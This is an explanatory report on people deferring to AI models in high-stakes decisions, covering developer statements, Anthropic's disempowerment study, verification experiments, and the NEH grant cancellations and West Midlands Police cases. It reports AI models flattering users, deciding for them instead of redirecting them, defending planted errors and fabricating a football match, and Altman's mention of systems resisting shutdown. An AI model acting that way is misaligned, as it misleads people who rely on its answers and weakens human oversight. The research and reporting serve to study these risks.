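# AI Models Treated as Authorities in High-Stakes Decisions: What Frontier Developers Fear, Require and Leave Open

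## What is the concern, and which developers have stated it?

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can produce an answer to almost any question. People now ask them questions on which someone's medical treatment, income or legal position depends. The concern is that people then decide based on the answer alone, without checking it. This is most serious in high-stakes decisions, meaning those that materially affect someone's health, safety, rights, money, work or access to essential services.

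Suppose a benefits official has to decide whether a claimant qualifies for disability support. She pastes his sixty-page file into a chat assistant and asks whether he meets the rules. The reply is three clear paragraphs concluding that he doesn't, because his earnings went over the limit in two of the qualifying months. She signs the refusal and opens the next file.

She has deferred to the model. *Deference* means letting a model's output settle a question instead of using it as one input. She skipped *verification*, which means checking the output against evidence that does not come from the model before acting on it. Opening the payslips and the regulation would count as verification, but asking the assistant whether it is sure would not, because that answer also comes from the model.

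Deference is not a mistake in itself. The model may be right about the earnings, in which case the claimant gets the refusal he would have got anyway. *Overreliance* means accepting wrong output, or delegating a decision to a model when that is inappropriate, for instance because the law reserves the judgement for the official. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and overlook evidence against it. For example, the official may read past an employer's letter explaining that one of the two payments was back pay, because she already has her answer.

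The usual safeguard is *human review*, also called human-in-the-loop, in which a person who can change or reject an output examines it before it takes effect. The official's signature looks the same whether she spent forty minutes or four seconds on the payslips, which is one reason deference is hard for outsiders to detect.

Four parties are involved in her decision. The developer trained the model. The deployer, here the agency or a contractor that sold it a tool, put the model to use. The official is the decision-maker. The claimant is the affected person and is in the weakest position. He knows where the back pay came from, but he may never have used the model and may not know that the official did. In private use, these roles overlap. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a chest pain can wait until Monday is both decision-maker and affected person, and OpenAI is both developer and deployer.

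This concern differs from model error alone, because the claimant is harmed only if the assistant gives a wrong answer and someone acts on it. If the assistant misreads the earnings limit and the official catches the error, she loses ten minutes.

Persuasion also differs from deference, although the two are easy to confuse. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed persuasion with the economist Tyler Cowen in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Altman worried that if the whole world talks to one model, it might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. That may be a fair answer on persuasion, but it does little to address deference. A person who would never let a chatbot change her politics may still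 accept its answer about an earnings limit. The official had no view of the claim before she asked, so the model did not have to change her mind.

AI agents, models that can act on a computer by themselves, can work without anyone signing off on their actions. In January 2026, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told developers that he had resolved not to give Codex, the company's coding agent, full access to his computer. He changed his mind after two hours because the agent seemed to do reasonable things, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*. His worry was security, and a model acting autonomously raises questions that the benefits office example does not. But in both cases, failures are so rare that people stop looking for them.

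### When deference is reasonable

People defer all the time, and mostly they are right to. Deference is reasonable when the source is known to be reliable for this kind of case, someone can detect errors in time, and a person or body is accountable. A nurse can trust a thermometer without verifying it because she knows how reliable it is for this kind of reading, she would notice a gross error (such as a reading of 31°C for a patient who is chatting), and the hospital is accountable for what follows. An AI model's fluent prose makes it hard to judge whether any of these conditions is met.

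The first issue is reliability. At a Federal Reserve conference on bank capital in July 2025, Altman recalled a survey in which academics supposedly guessed that half of the answers from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, were hallucinations, meaning confident statements with no basis in fact. He said the real figure was 0.1 percent or maybe even less, but named no source for either number (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025).

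Even if the lower error rate of 0.1 percent were right, an official who decides twenty claims a week would meet one wrong answer in about fifty weeks, which gives her very little reason to stay alert. An agency that decides 200,000 claims a year in the same way would issue 200 wrong decisions. Tired officials working unaided might make more errors than that, which is the legitimate argument for deferring. But 0.1 percent would be an average over everything people ask. It wouldn't show the error rate for disability claims with irregular earnings, which is the rate the claimant cares about.

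The wording of an answer also reveals little about whether it is correct. OpenAI acknowledged this in its 2023 *GPT-4 System Card* (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and risks). GPT-4 still made up facts and doubled down on incorrect information, often more convincingly than earlier models, partly because of its authoritative tone and partly because the false details appeared among many accurate ones. OpenAI added that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because truthful answers build trust. For example, an official might test the assistant on rules she knows by heart, find it right every time, and then trust it on a rule she has never read.

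Cautious phrasing may not prevent overreliance. It helps only if the model is well *calibrated*, meaning that how confident it sounds matches how often it is right, and OpenAI conceded that GPT-4 did not always admit its limitations accurately. Some of the company's early studies suggested that hedging could itself foster overreliance, because users came to trust a model that seemed so careful. Users might also stop noticing the caveats over time, and a disclaimer that appears on every answer doesn't help them identify the unreliable ones.

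Errors in eligibility decisions also surface late or never, because claimants who are wrongly approved won't appeal, and those who are wrongly refused may do so only if they understand the letter and have the strength for it. It also becomes harder to hold anyone accountable. The official can say that she followed the tool, the agency can point to its contractor, and the contractor can point to the developer. The developer can in turn point to its usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may use its models for.

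### What the developers have said

OpenAI stated the concern early. Its GPT-4 system card defined overreliance as excessive trust in and dependence on the model, which can lead to unnoticed mistakes and inadequate oversight. Users such as the official in the benefits office might stop watching for errors because they trust the model, supply less oversight than the setting calls for, or use the model in fields where they lack the expertise to spot a mistake.

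The card also contains a forecast that matters more than the definition. OpenAI expected overreliance to grow with a model's capability and reach, because users challenge and verify answers less as mistakes get harder for an average user to detect and general trust rises. Users may also fail to learn skills, or lose skills they had, which makes verification harder still. If this is right, better models will not solve the problem and could well make it worse. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the forecast is about people, so newer models do not make it obsolete.

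OpenAI's remedies were modest compared with the problem it described. It listed documentation and hedging language as existing measures and wrote that much depended on deployers, the businesses building on its models. It said they should document what their systems can and cannot do, avoid misleading claims (including any suggestion that the system is human) and tell users to evaluate outputs critically. This leaves a gap when people use ChatGPT directly, because there is no separate deployer and OpenAI itself is responsible for the warnings and design.

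Microsoft (2024) argued in a publication on appropriate reliance that overreliance weakens human oversight, which policymakers and practitioners treat as an important way to limit the harm that generative AI causes. Users who rely too much on a system have difficulty identifying and correcting its mistakes. Microsoft also gave a commercial reason for concern. Users form their picture of what a system can do early on, and if that picture is wrong, their trust erodes and they may abandon the product.

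The OpenAI card and the Microsoft publication are company documents. Altman's 2025 statements are personal remarks that don't commit OpenAI to anything, but they go further than either document.

At the Federal Reserve conference, an audience member asked Altman what keeps him up at night. He described three categories of risk. A hostile actor could get superintelligence first and use it for an attack. Humans could lose control of a system that resists being switched off. The third, which he found harder to imagine but "quite scary", is that the models "kind of accidentally take over the world". In this scenario, they become so ingrained in society, and so much smarter than people, that people have to rely on them without understanding what they do. Society could then "veer in a sort of strange direction", he said, without any model rebelling or anyone acting malevolently.

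He gave a short-term example and a long-term one. The short-term example was young people who say they cannot make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything, and who will do whatever it says. In the Federal Reserve transcript, he calls this "emotional over-reliance" and says it is really common among young people and "feels really bad" to him. He said OpenAI was studying it but gave no figure for how common it is. Anthropic has since looked for related patterns in 1.5 million conversations with its own model. He added that it would feel bad and dangerous even if ChatGPT gave far better advice than any human therapist.

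Altman's long-term example was a US president who cannot do better than follow the recommendation of a future "ChatGPT-7", and cannot really understand it either. He imagined doing the same himself and handing OpenAI over to the model. He said that each such choice might be correct on its own, but society would still have moved a significant part of its decision-making to a system it does not fully understand.

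Unlike the concern about the benefits office, this one applies even when the model gives no wrong answers. Altman mostly reported a feeling, but OpenAI gave a firmer reason in the GPT-4 card: if many banks consult the same model about risks in the economy, their decisions may become correlated and create systemic risks that did not exist before. A recommendation can be sensible for each bank and still be harmful when all of them follow it on the same day. The loss of skills is another reason, since people who have stopped making a kind of decision are poorly placed to notice when the advice turns bad.

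Altman led into his example of a president with the history of computer chess. For a while after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a human working with a chess program played better than the program alone. Then the programs improved until the human's contribution only made the play worse. This suggests that human involvement can make decisions worse, but in chess anyone can check by counting wins. Presidents, judges and benefits officials have no comparable measure, and it is unclear how a president would learn that he could not do better than the model. Most high-stakes decisions therefore lack the good grounds that chess players had for deferring to the machine.

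In the same hour Altman also praised the technology's customers, saying that Morgan Stanley, Bank of New York and many other financial institutions had worked out how to structure it enough to rely on it for critical processes. When an economist asked about credit decisions that pick up unwanted patterns, Altman said that this was deeply outside his expertise, then suggested that users can simply instruct a model to ignore certain factors and that AI could become a "significant debiasing force". On medicine, he called ChatGPT a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world, but he did not want to entrust his own medical fate to it "with no human doctor in the loop". If he believes the first claim, it is not obvious what the doctor adds. The doctor might add accountability but, by the logic of his chess story, would not add accuracy.

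Two months earlier he had described similar behaviour among young people in a different tone. Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025) records his answer to a question about "cool use cases" among young users, at an event the venture-capital firm held in May 2025. He first mentions elaborate set-ups with connected files and memorised prompts, which he calls "cool and impressive". He then says that young people don't really make life decisions without asking ChatGPT what they should do, and that it has the full context on everyone in their lives. He voiced no worry about this. The May and July remarks do not strictly contradict each other, because his approval in May was only implied and asking before a decision is not the same as doing whatever the answer says. But asking ChatGPT is the first part of the behaviour that he said felt really bad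 in July, and OpenAI's stated ambition at the May event was to become people's "core AI subscription". Lake (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Gen Z and millennials are using ChatGPT*, an article for Fortune, reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond when asked whether it is safe or reliable to use ChatGPT for advice.

Altman remained ambivalent. In August 2025 he posted that he could imagine many people trusting ChatGPT's advice for their most important decisions, and that this made him "uneasy". TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* said it was hard not to hear a man preaching while he profits. In October Altman told Tyler Cowen that users had consistently reported ChatGPT as their most trusted product from a big technology company, even when its errors were a worse problem, and he called this very odd on the surface. In the same interview, published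 in full by Conversations with Tyler, he said that it would be to his shame if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive, and that AI might be pretty good at most actual decision-making pretty soon. He was now using the handover of OpenAI to a model as a planning exercise, after using it in July to illustrate how things go wrong.

The number of quotations measures how often a chief executive speaks in public, which Altman does a great deal, so the quotations are not a basis for ranking the companies.

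Google's best-known statement on the subject is narrower than Altman's third category, because it concerns wrong answers and his category covers right ones as well. In a November 2025 BBC interview (*Don't blindly trust what AI tells you, says Google's Sundar Pichai*), Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, called AI models "prone to errors" and urged people to use them alongside other tools. His remark was not a formal position of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Gemini.

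GDN Online reported that some experts objected that big technology firms should make their systems more reliable instead of asking users to fact-check them. The objection is reasonable, especially in a case like a benefits office, where a warning to users never reaches the claimant, who doesn't use the system. But greater reliability alone would not address OpenAI's 2023 forecast that people will check a model's answers less because it is so often right.

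## How often do people let a model decide for them?

Nobody has a reliable count of how often people act on a model's answer without checking it. Developers can analyse conversations but can't see what users do afterwards, and experiments in which researchers watch people check answers usually involve low-stakes tasks. The evidence suggests that people rarely hand over their judgement entirely but often accept single answers without visibly checking them.

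The largest study of conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, so the company was partly evaluating its own product, though few outsiders could have obtained Anthropic's data. The machine-learning conference ICML later accepted the paper for its 2026 meeting.

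### What the researchers looked for

Sharma and colleagues call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't match their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mainly rated *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what patients understand about their health. That control creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never misuses it.

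They rated conversations for three kinds of distortion potential. For example, a woman might ask Claude about a difficult relationship. If Claude has heard only her side and tells her that her partner is clearly a narcissist, the conversation has *reality distortion potential*, because she may come to believe something false. If she asks whether she is wrong to stay and Claude gives a verdict, it has *value judgement distortion potential*, because Claude's values may replace hers. If Claude writes the break-up message and she sends it word for word, it has *action distortion potential*.

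Each kind has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. On the action scale, asking "should I send this now?" is mild. Regularly delegating significant but isolated decisions is moderate, and outsourcing many decisions across different areas of life is severe.

The researchers separately rated *authority projection*, which means treating the assistant as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. It ranges from mild, such as telling Claude "you're the expert on this", to severe, such as submitting completely to its wisdom. They classed it, along with emotional attachment, dependency and vulnerability, as an amplifying factor that might make disempowerment more likely. They did not count it as disempowerment in itself, since people also treat doctors as authorities, often rightly.

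AI models, rather than people, read the conversations to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35 percent. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one on all seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user who came back to say she regretted sending the message. Finally, it grouped similar conversations and summarised what they had in common.

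To test Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on the same seven scales. Opus matched 74 percent of the resulting 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96 percent. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded about 12 percent of those rated moderate or severe on any scale, which probably makes the published rates a little low.

An error in the other direction could be larger. The researchers reported severe reality distortion potential in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. If Opus had wrongly rated only 1 percent of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, it would have produced about 1,100 false cases. Fifty conversations are too few to rule that out. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. The rates for moderate and severe cases combined should be somewhat more reliable, because many conversations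 wrongly rated severe would really be moderate.

### What they found

Anthropic published the rates in its own summary of the study:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

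Severe cases are rare in every row. But Sharma and colleagues point out that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

The action distortion row is the most informative about who decides. Action distortion is the rarest of the three potentials at the severe level and the most common at the moderate level. Moderate or severe potential appeared in 13,172 conversations, or about 1 in 114. People very rarely hand over everything, but they more often hand over some significant decisions. Users asked "what should I do" or "what do I say", Claude supplied a complete script or plan, and they often answered with something like "perfect". Personal relationships were the most common subject, followed by careers, with legal and medical decisions coming up less often.

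Users mostly asked Claude to decide for them. Anthropic described them as voluntarily ceding their judgement and said Claude obliged instead of redirecting them. The most common mechanism of reality distortion was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Outright fabrication was rare. This suggests that Claude usually wasn't talking users out of their own views, since in most of the flagged conversations they either already held the view or wanted someone else to form it.

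The researchers found signs of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent of conversations and actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent. Some users had sent Claude's draft to a partner or relative and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably lower bounds, because they include only people who revealed the outcome in the same conversation, and someone who regrets a message a month later has little reason to return to it. The researchers detected no actual distortion of value judgements, but they had found no genuine examples to test that classifier on.

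Moderate or severe potential of any kind varied widely by subject, appearing in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health and under 1 percent of those about software development. Anthropic's description of the same chart gives slightly higher rates of about 9.5 percent for relationships and 5.6 percent for health, and adds about 3 percent for law and government and 1.2 percent for business and finance. The scales are built around personal values and distorted beliefs, and a question about a tax threshold involves neither if Claude answers it correctly, so the low rate for finance doesn't mean that people check financial answers more carefully.

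Among conversations with at least moderate potential, the share with signs of actual distortion rose with the severity of authority projection. Only attachment had a comparably strong association. This supports the worry that people who see a model as an authority are more likely to act on its answers, but it is a correlation in a small and odd group. The researchers described 539 conversations with authority projection. In the most common type, users treated Claude as an expert or mentor. In the next most common type, users reversed the roles and made Claude call *them* "Master", which the classifier should not have picked up. People who announce their submission to a chatbot may also be more likely to report back on what they did, which would make distortion easier to detect in their conversations.

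An official who asks Claude whether a claimant qualifies, reads the answer and signs the decision would score very low on this scale, because she can treat the model as an expert without calling it one.

### Is it becoming more common?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Signs of actual distortion rose in the summer of 2025 and fell again towards the end of the period.

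People started asking about more personal subjects, but that can't explain all of the increase, because the rates also rose within the high-risk subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up gradually over several months. Users may also have become more comfortable confiding in a chatbot.

The least alarming explanation is that the mix of conversations receiving feedback changed. As models improve, fewer people give a thumbs down because Claude got something basic wrong, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the remaining feedback. The measured rate would then rise even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence for OpenAI's 2023 forecast that people would check less as models got better.

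### Users liked these conversations

For all three kinds, users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was below average where there were signs that someone had actually acted against their own values or judgement, which is unsurprising, since regret was one of the signs. In cases of actual reality distortion, where users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, approval was still above average.

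This makes user feedback a poor way to expose the problem, because people who still believe a false answer have no reason to complain about it, unlike people who regret a message. The comparison is limited because the ratings apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

The ratings also matter because developers use human preferences to train assistants. They commonly build a *preference model*, which learns which answers people prefer and then scores the assistant's answers during training. If people prefer answers that tell them what to do, the preference model might reward the assistant for giving those answers.

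Sharma and colleagues tested this with one of Anthropic's own preference models. They had Claude write 3,600 artificial conversations whose last message invited a disempowering answer, and kept the 360 most likely to draw one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets of these candidates. As the sets grew, the share of disempowering answers among those selected would rise if the model tended to score them above other answers, and fall if it tended to score them below.

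The share hardly changed. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not make Claude more likely to decide for people, as the raw ratings might have, or less likely to. The grader sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference, so the test could have missed a small effect.

### What goes uncounted

Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, so they could not see whether a user had checked an answer online, asked a friend or called a doctor, and they usually could not see what the user did next. Their sample came only from the consumer version of Claude, so we can't learn from it how officials, lawyers or nurses behave when they use a model at work.

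A more basic objection is that the scales miss good advice that slowly weakens independent judgement. Someone might ask Claude about her mortgage, her medication and her employment contract for two years, get sound answers, and by the end no longer try to work such things out herself. Each conversation might look harmless, and the change would appear only across all of them.

The researchers excluded most of this by definition. They write that losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values, and they give forgetting how to navigate by the stars once you have GPS as an example of a loss that isn't. They also distinguish disempowerment from deference, which they don't consider inherently a problem. This is reasonable for their purposes, because otherwise relying on a good doctor or an accurate map would count as disempowering.

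The objection is also slightly too strong, because the action scale does cover people who hand over value-laden decisions, even if the advice is good. The objection holds up much better for factual questions. If Claude gives accurate information, the reality scale records no distortion, however blindly the user follows it. The scale also misses some wrong answers, because the classifier's instructions exclude task failures such as wrong calculations. A benefits official who accepted a miscalculated earnings figure might therefore not appear in these statistics. Altman's president, who follows correct recommendations that he doesn't understand, wouldn't appear either.

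The study measured behaviours related to deference, mostly in private life, so its rates do not estimate how often people defer. The rate of deference to factual answers could be far higher.

### Do people check?

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied what users typed immediately after an assistant's answer, using public collections of conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Of 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7 percent asked for support or disputed the answer. In the other 71.3 percent, the user carried on without visibly questioning it.

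This figure doesn't measure how often people verify answers. Even "Are you sure?" counts as checking, while a user who confirmed the answer by looking up the regulation in another window would count as accepting it. The analysis also leaves out the final answer in every conversation, because no message follows it, and that may well be the answer people acted on. The data are even less representative because they include only conversations that people chose to share or donate.

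Biswas and Lin also found that many answers invoked outside evidence without giving the reader a direct way to open it, which may make them hard to check. About 32 percent of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33 percent contained an explicit web address. The collections may not have preserved every source that users saw on screen.

Experiments can show more, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people a GPT-4 assistant with planted errors. The participants ranked items by their usefulness for surviving on the Moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task and could use a search engine. The researchers prepared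 a wrong ranking, 11 errors for the article summary and 20 for the travel advice. The assistant defended its errors when participants challenged them.

The researchers logged every click, scroll, keystroke and paste, and measured how much the errors carried over into the finished work. In the travel task, people who relied heavily on the assistant pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and rarely edited them. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text. They also tended to read the instructions closely at the start. In the ranking task, they read the assistant's answer and then ranked the items themselves, while heavy reliers went back to the assistant for each item.

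Nine people paused, apparently doubting the answer, and then asked the assistant about it. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another participant recalled discussing his disagreement with the assistant until "it convinced me". These people had noticed that something might be wrong, which is what warnings usually try to achieve, but they raised their doubts with the assistant that had made the error, even though a search engine was available on the same screen.

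Liu and colleagues did not report how often people checked overall, and the setting probably encouraged shortcuts. The participants came from two universities and were 22 years old on average. They had little time, nothing important depended on their answers, and the researchers had told them to use the assistant. A lawyer working on a client's case might check more because the answer matters, or less because she is busier.

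Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded the web pages that 199 people visited while answering six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones, which they could check wherever they liked. Some people always checked and others never did. Their existing opinions of chatbots explained the decision to check better than any feature of the answer did.

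The questions were trivia and paid ten pence each. If this result holds more widely, people check mainly out of habit and aim their checks poorly. Those who always check waste time on correct answers, while those who never check accept the wrong ones. Participants agreed with a wrong chatbot more often when its tone was warm than when it was neutral. Surprisingly, participants who consulted another AI source were more accurate, while web searches did not predict higher accuracy. This is a weak basis for recommending a second model, which can supply independent evidence but may also repeat the first one's mistake.

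In interviews and written answers, participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they check a model's answer when it looks strange or when a mistake would matter, for instance in a university essay. Eleven percent said they don't check at all. The study was qualitative, so this percentage doesn't describe the general public.

The claim that people check more carefully when a question concerns their health than when it comes from a quiz rests mostly on what they say about themselves. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that none had compared how people treat different kinds of content within the same experiment. Researchers have studied both medical questions and trivia, but not in a way that isolates the effect of the subject. One earlier experiment with medical questions,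 by Kim and colleagues, suggests the opposite. People with access to AI checked facts significantly less often than people without it and performed worse, according to Yazan and colleagues.

Blanchard and colleagues were interested in chatbots that an organisation offers to customers, patients, students or citizens. Users may reasonably treat such a chatbot's answers as the organisation's own, which gives them an extra reason not to question them. The review distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it, because people can do one without the others. Liu's hesitant participants, for example, were sceptical of the answer but relied on it anyway. All 18 studies in the review examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism. Field studies of real organisations' chatbots are rare, so there is very little evidence on how a claimant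 treats an answer from a benefits agency's own assistant.

The review also describes a large medical trial which suggests that people don't simply adopt what a model tells them. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten clinical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. The models, which included GPT-4o, named relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases when tested alone. People using those models named them in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than a control group using its usual resources. These models are now old, but a better model would not automatically close the gap, because it arose in the exchange between person and model. A hospital that wants patients to rely on a chatbot would need to know how accurate patients are when using it, because the chatbot's own test score could be badly misleading.

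## What has happened when institutions acted on unchecked output?

Conversation logs rarely show what an organisation did with a model's answer. Court files and inspectors' reports are more useful, because a judge or an inspector can demand the organisation's emails. But these records cover only cases in which somebody sued, complained or started an inspection, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is.

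A model's output may be false, as when it lists earnings that a claimant never had. It is also a failure for an institution to adopt an output as its reason for a decision without examining it, even if the output is right.

### Humanities grants in the United States

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and museums. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed what had happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, and ruled the cancellations unlawful.

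The people who used ChatGPT, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, belonged to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut federal spending. They did not work for NEH, and neither had any experience in government or in awarding grants. NEH staff had already reviewed the grants made since January 2021 and rated their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects that Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Where staff saw no connection, they wrote "N/A".

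Fox went back over the N/A grants to find more to cancel. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no and an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh did not open the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of the surviving laws of classical Rome, because the edition would contribute to understanding Roman history and law. It also answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted its new exhibit to be "inclusive", and for old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. Its answer for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments was a summary of the project followed by "#DEI".

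McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred the answer Fox wanted and gave it. That would be sycophancy, but nobody tested the idea, and the wording of the question alone may explain the answers. Almost any project about history or culture relates to diversity "at all", and a 120-character answer leaves little room to weigh anything. A better model might have said no to the Roman laws, but it would still have been answering a bad question from a two-line description.

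Some of ChatGPT's answers were correct by Fox's standard. It also flagged a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour, and Fox testified that this was correct because the film was about marginalised female voices. The fault lay in cancelling a grant for that reason. McMahon held that the accuracy of the labels did not affect whether the cancellations were lawful.

The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, was the person with the legal authority to check the lists. They had a column headed "DEI Rationale", but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the entries. He still noticed that some made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and DOGE staff sent the termination letters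 with his name typed at the bottom.

The person who reviewed the output found mistakes and reported them in writing, but this changed nothing because he had no real power to reject the output. Fox had that power, but neither he nor the government could name a case in which he had read ChatGPT's rationale, disagreed with it and left the grant in place.

It's less clear how many grants were kept or cancelled because of ChatGPT. DOGE listed about 1,477 for cancellation and kept only about 40 from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. McMahon found that 1,057 grants ended solely because of the DEI label. The rest ended because the previous administration had awarded them. Some of the DEI labels may have come from the agency's own staff, since Fox merged their ratings with ChatGPT's answers.

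*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) goes too far in saying that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's outputs as the basis for terminating more than 1,400 grants. DOGE also cancelled hundreds of grants without a DEI label, so a "no" from ChatGPT would probably have saved very few. ChatGPT mainly supplied reasons, which let two people attach an individual explanation to each of many projects they had not studied.

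The grantees had no way of knowing this. Their letters said that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and did not mention ChatGPT. When they sued, the government produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none showed that AI had been used. McMahon ordered a proper search, which turned up about 3,700 more documents and revealed how the prompts had been used. Few people who lose a grant or a benefit can bring a federal lawsuit to find out how it happened. Some of these grantees had planned their work around the money. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, had taken leave from teaching because her grant required it, according to her complaint.

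The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this and saw no distinction between the government and ChatGPT, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She pointed out that lawyers could equally plead "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" after filing briefs with invented citations.

This clearly answers the worry that responsibility disappears between the user, the agency and the developer, but the ruling is narrower than it may seem. McMahon found that the cancellations violated First Amendment speech protections and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority over the grants. All three findings would have stood even if Fox had read every application and written each rationale himself.

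The grantees also argued that canceling grants en masse without considering each one was arbitrary. That claim came closest to the problem of unchecked output, but McMahon declined jurisdiction over it. Her judgment therefore makes an institution answerable for the reasons it takes from a model, but does not decide whether failing to check those reasons is itself unlawful.

The judge ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and inform every affected grantee, but did not require it to pay out the money immediately. It was unclear at the time whether the government planned to appeal, according to Manila Bulletin's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026).

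### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. The city had banned the Israeli club's supporters from attending. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told Parliament, in *West Midlands Police*, that Birmingham City Council made the decision on the advice of a safety advisory group, a panel that advises on the risks of public events. The group had acted on a recommendation by West Midlands Police.

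The police had supported their recommendation with an account of earlier matches involving Maccabi fans, including one against West Ham United in London that never took place. Microsoft's assistant Copilot had made up the match, and the police included it in their evidence to the advisory group.

Anyone could have found the mistake by looking up Maccabi's past fixtures. The force had the first duty to check, since it was presenting the match as fact. The advisory group and the council could have checked too, but they had good reason to assume the police already had, because the invented match reached them as police information with no sign that it came from a chatbot.

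The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match cited in its assessment had come from a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter to the Home Affairs Committee, which was investigating the ban, saying that the match had come from Copilot. A council is unlikely to find out where a claim in a police assessment came from when the head of the force doesn't know.

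The police would very likely have recommended the ban even without the erroneous West Ham game, because they had relied much more heavily on accounts of violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in November 2024. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found several other inaccuracies in the evidence and concluded that confirmation bias had affected how the force gathered and used its information. These findings are in a letter of 14 January 2026, part of its *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026).

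That makes Copilot a minor cause of the ban, but the episode still shows how an organisation can accept a false answer. Staff are less likely to check an invented match that supports what their organisation already wants to do than one that contradicts it. The force might well have made a similar mistake with an unreliable website.

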